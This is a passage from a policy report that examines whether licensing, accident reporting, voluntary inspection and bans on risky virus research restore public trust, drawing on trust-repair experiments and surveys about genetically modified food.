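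Canada's system has a firmer legal basis. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires almost anyone who works with disease-causing microbes in a laboratory to hold a license, whoever funds the work, and breaking the law can bring criminal penalties. The United States has no comparable law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the main federal program with legal force covers only certain listed agents and toxins, and other federal rules generally leave out privately funded work.

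Licensed laboratories in Canada must report accidental exposures to the Public Health Agency of Canada, which publishes yearly figures on how many occurred and what went wrong. The agency does not name the laboratories, so neighbors cannot tell from the figures whether an accident happened nearby. The US program also publishes yearly figures, but only for its listed agents. NIH's draft would go further than Canada in one respect, because each report would appear on the website of the institution where the accident happened. But it would not cover a private company with no NIH funding, which in Canada would need a license and would have to report the accident.

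## Does stronger oversight restore trust?

Canada's licensing law and NIH's draft rules on accident reports could make laboratories safer without changing anyone's opinion of them. New oversight can restore trust after a breach only if people notice it, believe it works, and see it as a sign that the institution has changed. Researchers have tested some of these conditions, mostly in studies of companies and job applicants.

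### Apology, denial and the kind of lapse

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant. People at her previous firm had accused her of understating a client's income on a tax return. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules (a lapse of competence), and others that she had done it on purpose (a lapse of integrity). She then either apologized and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

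The table gives the students' average willingness to hire her, on a seven-point scale. The first two columns of figures come from a pilot study of 71 other students, who rated her just before and just after the accusation.

| Accusation | Before it | Before she replied | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She did not know the rules | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| She broke them on purpose | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

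An apology worked slightly better than a denial for ignorance, but a denial worked much better for dishonesty. People treat one lie as stronger evidence about a person than one mistake, so admitting a mistake does less damage. Neither reply fully restored willingness to hire her.

In a second experiment, 444 students learned what the state accounting board had concluded. When it found her guilty of the deliberate fraud, students who had heard her deny it were less willing to hire her (2.82) than students who had heard her apologize (4.07). Both groups rated her integrity at roughly 2.7 out of 7. Kim and colleagues worried that the penalty for a false denial was too small to discourage lying. The two experiments together suggest that a guilty applicant would gain 0.88 points of willingness to hire from a denial that was not exposed and lose 1.25 from one that was, so lying would benefit her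 on average if the chance of exposure were below about 40%. This is a rough figure from students judging a stranger, but it is close to the one-in-three threshold in the earlier invented example of a laboratory deciding whether to hide an accident.

The accountant did the same thing in both versions, and only the explanation differed. Much of the argument over EcoHealth's late grant report is also about the explanation, namely whether the nonprofit was locked out of an online system or deliberately held back its results. Morens apologized to Congress for how he handled federal records, according to NPR, but denied trying to evade the law. Until he pleaded guilty, his response was close to the most effective combination in these experiments.

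### What organizations have to do

An agency's failure usually involves many people, so one statement is unlikely to restore trust. Gillespie and Dietz, in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, divide trust repair into two tasks. The first is to reduce distrust by making the misconduct hard to repeat, through rules, monitoring, penalties and the removal of bad incentives. These constraints substitute for lost trust, because people who doubt the managers' honesty can still believe that cheating would be hard to get away with.

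In their view, constraints do "not go far enough" because having no reason to distrust someone is not a reason to trust them. The second task is therefore to show competence, honesty and concern for others, for example by apologizing, paying compensation for the harm and keeping new promises. These signals also have to be consistent. A code of ethics does little good if managers still reward staff for hitting targets by any means.

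Gillespie and Dietz depart from Kim's results on denial. They think an organization that has failed is always partly responsible, so the evidence will contradict a denial. They recommend acknowledging the failure quickly, expressing regret and announcing a full investigation. They also advise against silence, citing experiments on refusing to comment in *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007). Fauci's refusal to testify may therefore have been legally sound and still have reduced trust in him.

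This theory concerns employees' trust in their employer, and the paper does not test it. Employees can see whether managers have changed, while a laboratory's neighbors mostly cannot. Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey's *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation* followed one British utility as it tried to recover from a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. The study considered remedies including open investigations, apologies, penance and reform, but a single case cannot show how much each contributes.

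### Inviting inspectors in

Oversight does much more for an institution's reputation if the institution volunteers for it. Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, gave 198 Japanese students a real newspaper article about a company recalling electric pianos that might give people a shock. The students then read that the company had let a committee of academics and consumer representatives inspect its factory, and had promised to close the factory if the committee caught managers deceiving anyone. In one version the company offered this itself, and in the other it agreed after the government and consumer groups demanded it. The inspectors found nothing wrong in either version.

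On a five-point scale, students rated the company's motives, such as honesty and concern for customers, at 3.81 if it had volunteered for inspections and 2.77 if it had given in to demands for them. In a second experiment, 313 students read about a fast food chain that had used chicken from a country with bird flu, and one group read nothing about inspections. Volunteering again improved the company's reputation, but imposed inspections did not detectably improve it compared with no inspections. In a third experiment, volunteering also affected how people behaved when they had something at stake.

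A company's offer to accept stronger oversight is evidence of good character because a company with something to hide would be unlikely to make it. The same is true of a laboratory that voluntarily reports an accident. Nakayachi and Watabe give the example of Japanese beef, which consumers avoided for a long time after a cow tested positive for mad cow disease, even though the government had greatly tightened its checks.

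But students were judging the company after the inspections had ended. The researchers wrote the story that way so that the answers would reflect what students thought of the company, not their reassurance that someone was watching it. Imposed oversight might still persuade people to buy the piano while the inspectors were there. The first experiment also found that volunteering for inspections helped most among students who had liked the company beforehand. People who already dislike virus research may give a laboratory little credit for inviting inspectors.

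Volunteering for oversight may also do less to restore trust after concealment than after an honest mistake. In *Understanding the effects of substantive responses on trust following a transgression*, Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011) ran four experiments on penance and on regulation meant to prevent a repeat. Both repaired trust to the extent that people saw them as signs of repentance, but people found those signs less informative after a lapse of integrity than after a lapse of competence.

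By these standards, the US rules of 2017, 2024 and 2026 would do little for virologists' reputation, because the government imposed all three. The pause that flu researchers agreed to in 2012 was voluntary, but they also decided when to end it. A closer match to the piano company would be a laboratory that invited a local board to inspect it and gave the board the power to stop its work. In Slovic's nuclear study, a board like that raised trust more than anything else.

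### Explaining and listening

Explaining how science works does very little by itself. In January 2021, Agley, Xiao and colleagues randomly assigned 1,017 American adults to look at one of two infographics for at least a minute (*Intervening on Trust in Science to Reduce Belief in COVID-19 Misinformation*, 2021). One used butter and margarine to show why scientific advice changes as evidence comes in. The other was about hunting dogs. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in science rose by 0.03 points more in the first group, although the researchers had predicted a moderate effect. They found no direct effect on which claims about COVID-19 people believed or which precautions they planned to take.

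The test was weak because participants spent only a minute with a picture, and nobody had just deceived them. But the message also didn't address what people doubt after a concealment. One item on the trust questionnaire was whether scientists will protect each other even when they are wrong, and a lesson about margarine gives people no reason to change their answer to it.

Asking the public for its views might do more to restore trust, if people thought scientists would listen. Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues surveyed 7,066 Americans in September and October 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes on public engagement with scientists* (2026). About 86% agreed that science events should build trust between scientists and the public, and 78.6% thought scientists wanted to increase trust. But many people seem to expect scientists to use engagement to persuade them rather than to listen. Only 40.8%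 thought scientists valued hearing views that might change their minds about the ethics of their field, and 30.8% thought scientists enjoyed interacting with the public.

Americans are also divided about how much power they want over science. In the same survey, 51.3% agreed that science events should give the public a say in stopping research that crosses moral boundaries, but only 38.4% wanted events where "people like me" could tell scientists that an area was off-limits. *What We Don't Know About Public Perceptions of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports an April 2025 survey of 1,017 adults in which 61% wanted the public to have a say in whether and how new discoveries enter society. An association of science centers ran that survey, and its members earn their income from public engagement.

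People who are given real influence over research may also refuse it. Rinaldi and colleagues describe a German project on editing the genes of Bavarian livestock that consulted the people affected several times and chose with them which genes to edit. The first experiments succeeded, but the consultations indicated that local farmers were unlikely to use the technology. The Cambridge board of 1976, by contrast, accepted the research it reviewed after a hundred hours of work. A laboratory that consults its neighbors only to win their approval may not get it, and they may trust the laboratory less if it goes ahead anyway.

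### Trust in regulators

People who trust a technology's regulator tend to accept the technology, at least in surveys about genetically modified (GM) food. In a 2001 telephone survey of 342 Americans, one of several that Rinaldi and colleagues summarize, people who trusted the government were more likely to accept GM food. In a Dutch survey of 1,019 people the same year, those who trusted the government less, or campaign groups more, were more hostile to it. People who trust a watchdog are therefore more likely to accept a technology only if the watchdog approves of it.

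*Attitudes to genetically modified food over time* (2015) drew on samples of 8,821 Australians over ten years. According to Rinaldi and colleagues, trust in scientists and in watchdogs strongly predicted attitudes to GM plants for food. Australians were less positive about GM animals than about GM plants, especially in years of heavy media coverage, so a good regulator may struggle to keep public support during a scandal.

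These links do not show that creating a good regulator would win people over. People may distrust the regulators of GM food mainly because they dislike the food, as the associationist model holds. Rowe and Watermeyer, in a review for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body, found that some opposition to GM food had lasted for at least 20 years. For much of that time, European regulators enforced some of the strictest GM rules in the world. Opposition might have been greater without those rules, and Rowe and Watermeyer warn that there are too few large, long-term studies for firm conclusions.

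Trust may also depend on who regulates. Another American survey in Rinaldi's review asked 409 people whom they trusted on GM food. They trusted scientists, universities and medical professionals most, environmental groups moderately, and industry and government least. If the same is true of virus research, making the outside experts on the 2026 US policy's review body more visible than its officials would reassure more people.

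### Bans and prosecutions

Supporters of the 2025 and 2026 US measures, such as Bhattacharya, base their case on consent and see a ban as the public's chance to refuse a risk it never accepted. On this view, distrust was a reasonable response to officials who took a risk without asking the public, and a publicity campaign would be the wrong remedy. A similar argument can be made for punishment. Robert Fisher, the lawyer quoted earlier on the Morens case, told NPR that government officials are held to a higher standard because they swear an oath.

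Critics reply that prosecutions and political control of research undermine trust among a different group. NPR reports that some experts see the Morens case and the pursuit of Fauci as part of a broader undermining of science. People who now trust scientists are the most likely to agree. Mackey and colleagues found that 68.3% of Democrats and 35.4% of Republicans at least somewhat agreed that scientists act in the public's best interests. In the April 2025 survey in Issues in Science and Technology, 91% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans were concerned that federal changes and cuts might drive away top scientists. A measure that reassures one party could therefore alarm the other, and average trust might hardly change.

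The available before-and-after figures support neither side. Confidence in scientists hardly changed in either party between Pew's surveys of October 2024 and October 2025, the year in which HHS barred EcoHealth and Trump signed his order. Most people may not have noticed the measures. In April 2025, 77% of Americans had heard about recent cuts or changes to federal science programs, but only 15% said they could give specifics. Trust in the CDC did fall sharply in the first year of its new leadership, as critics would expect, but the agency's vaccine policy is a more likely reason than anything to do with virus experiments. All of these surveys came before the ban of July 2026 and Morens's plea in August.

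Experiments on punishment are more encouraging. Gillespie and Dietz cite work from 2005 in which punishing or regulating the offender raised trust. But a prosecution demanded by an institution's political opponents reveals much less about the institution's standards than its own discipline of staff does. House Republicans, not NIH, exposed Morens, so the case gives the public little reason to think that NIH would catch the next official who did the same.

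### Does a ban restore trust or remove the need for it?

A ban that prevents an experiment removes the need to trust a laboratory to do it safely, so it can make people safer without improving their opinion of virologists. Supporters could reasonably say that this is enough, since the aim was to protect the public and not virologists' reputation.

However, people still have to trust whoever enforces the ban. Similarly, Dutch people were more likely to support phasing out gas extraction if they thought the institutions in charge were honest. The woman in the worked example had come to think it 53% likely that her local laboratory hid its problems, and about 99% of the risk she feared came from that possibility. A ban that only candid laboratories obeyed would remove the other 1%. To get back under her limit of 1 in 5,000, she would have to believe that the ban stopped dishonest laboratories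 at least 62% of the time, almost exactly the reduction she needed from inspectors. Under the 2026 policy, enforcement depends heavily on researchers declaring their own work honestly.

A ban also prevents laboratories from earning trust. While it is in force, virologists cannot build a record of doing the work safely, and inspectors have nothing to report. If a later administration lifts the ban, the public will have to decide again whether to accept the research, with no better evidence about the researchers.

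### What a good test would measure

A better test would describe one project, such as the revised bird flu study, to several thousand people and vary only who reviews it. Some would read that the funding agency reviews its own grants, others that an independent body gives advice, and others that a local board can stop the work. Everyone would then say whether the project should go ahead and how likely an accident is, and rate the honesty of the laboratory and the reviewers separately.

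Half of each group would then learn of a breach, for example that the laboratory had waited ten weeks to tell the public about an infection, while the other half read unrelated news. Everyone would then answer the same questions again. If oversight restores trust, ratings of the laboratory's honesty should fall less or recover more under stronger oversight. If oversight only replaces trust, stronger oversight should lead more people to let the project continue while still thinking its staff are dishonest. The poll would need to ask about both trust and acceptance to distinguish these effects.

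To detect a difference of five percentage points in acceptance between two of this design's six groups, researchers would need about 1,600 people per group, or roughly 9,400 in total. That is fewer than Petersen and colleagues recruited for their vaccine experiments. Testing whether it matters that the laboratory volunteered for the review would roughly double the sample. Asking the same people again six months later would show whether the effects last, which single-session experiments cannot show.

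Researchers could also use NIH's draft rules on accident reports to measure trust outside an experiment. Pollsters could survey people near laboratories during the six months before a final version took effect, and again once the first reports were online. Towns without a laboratory could serve as a comparison.
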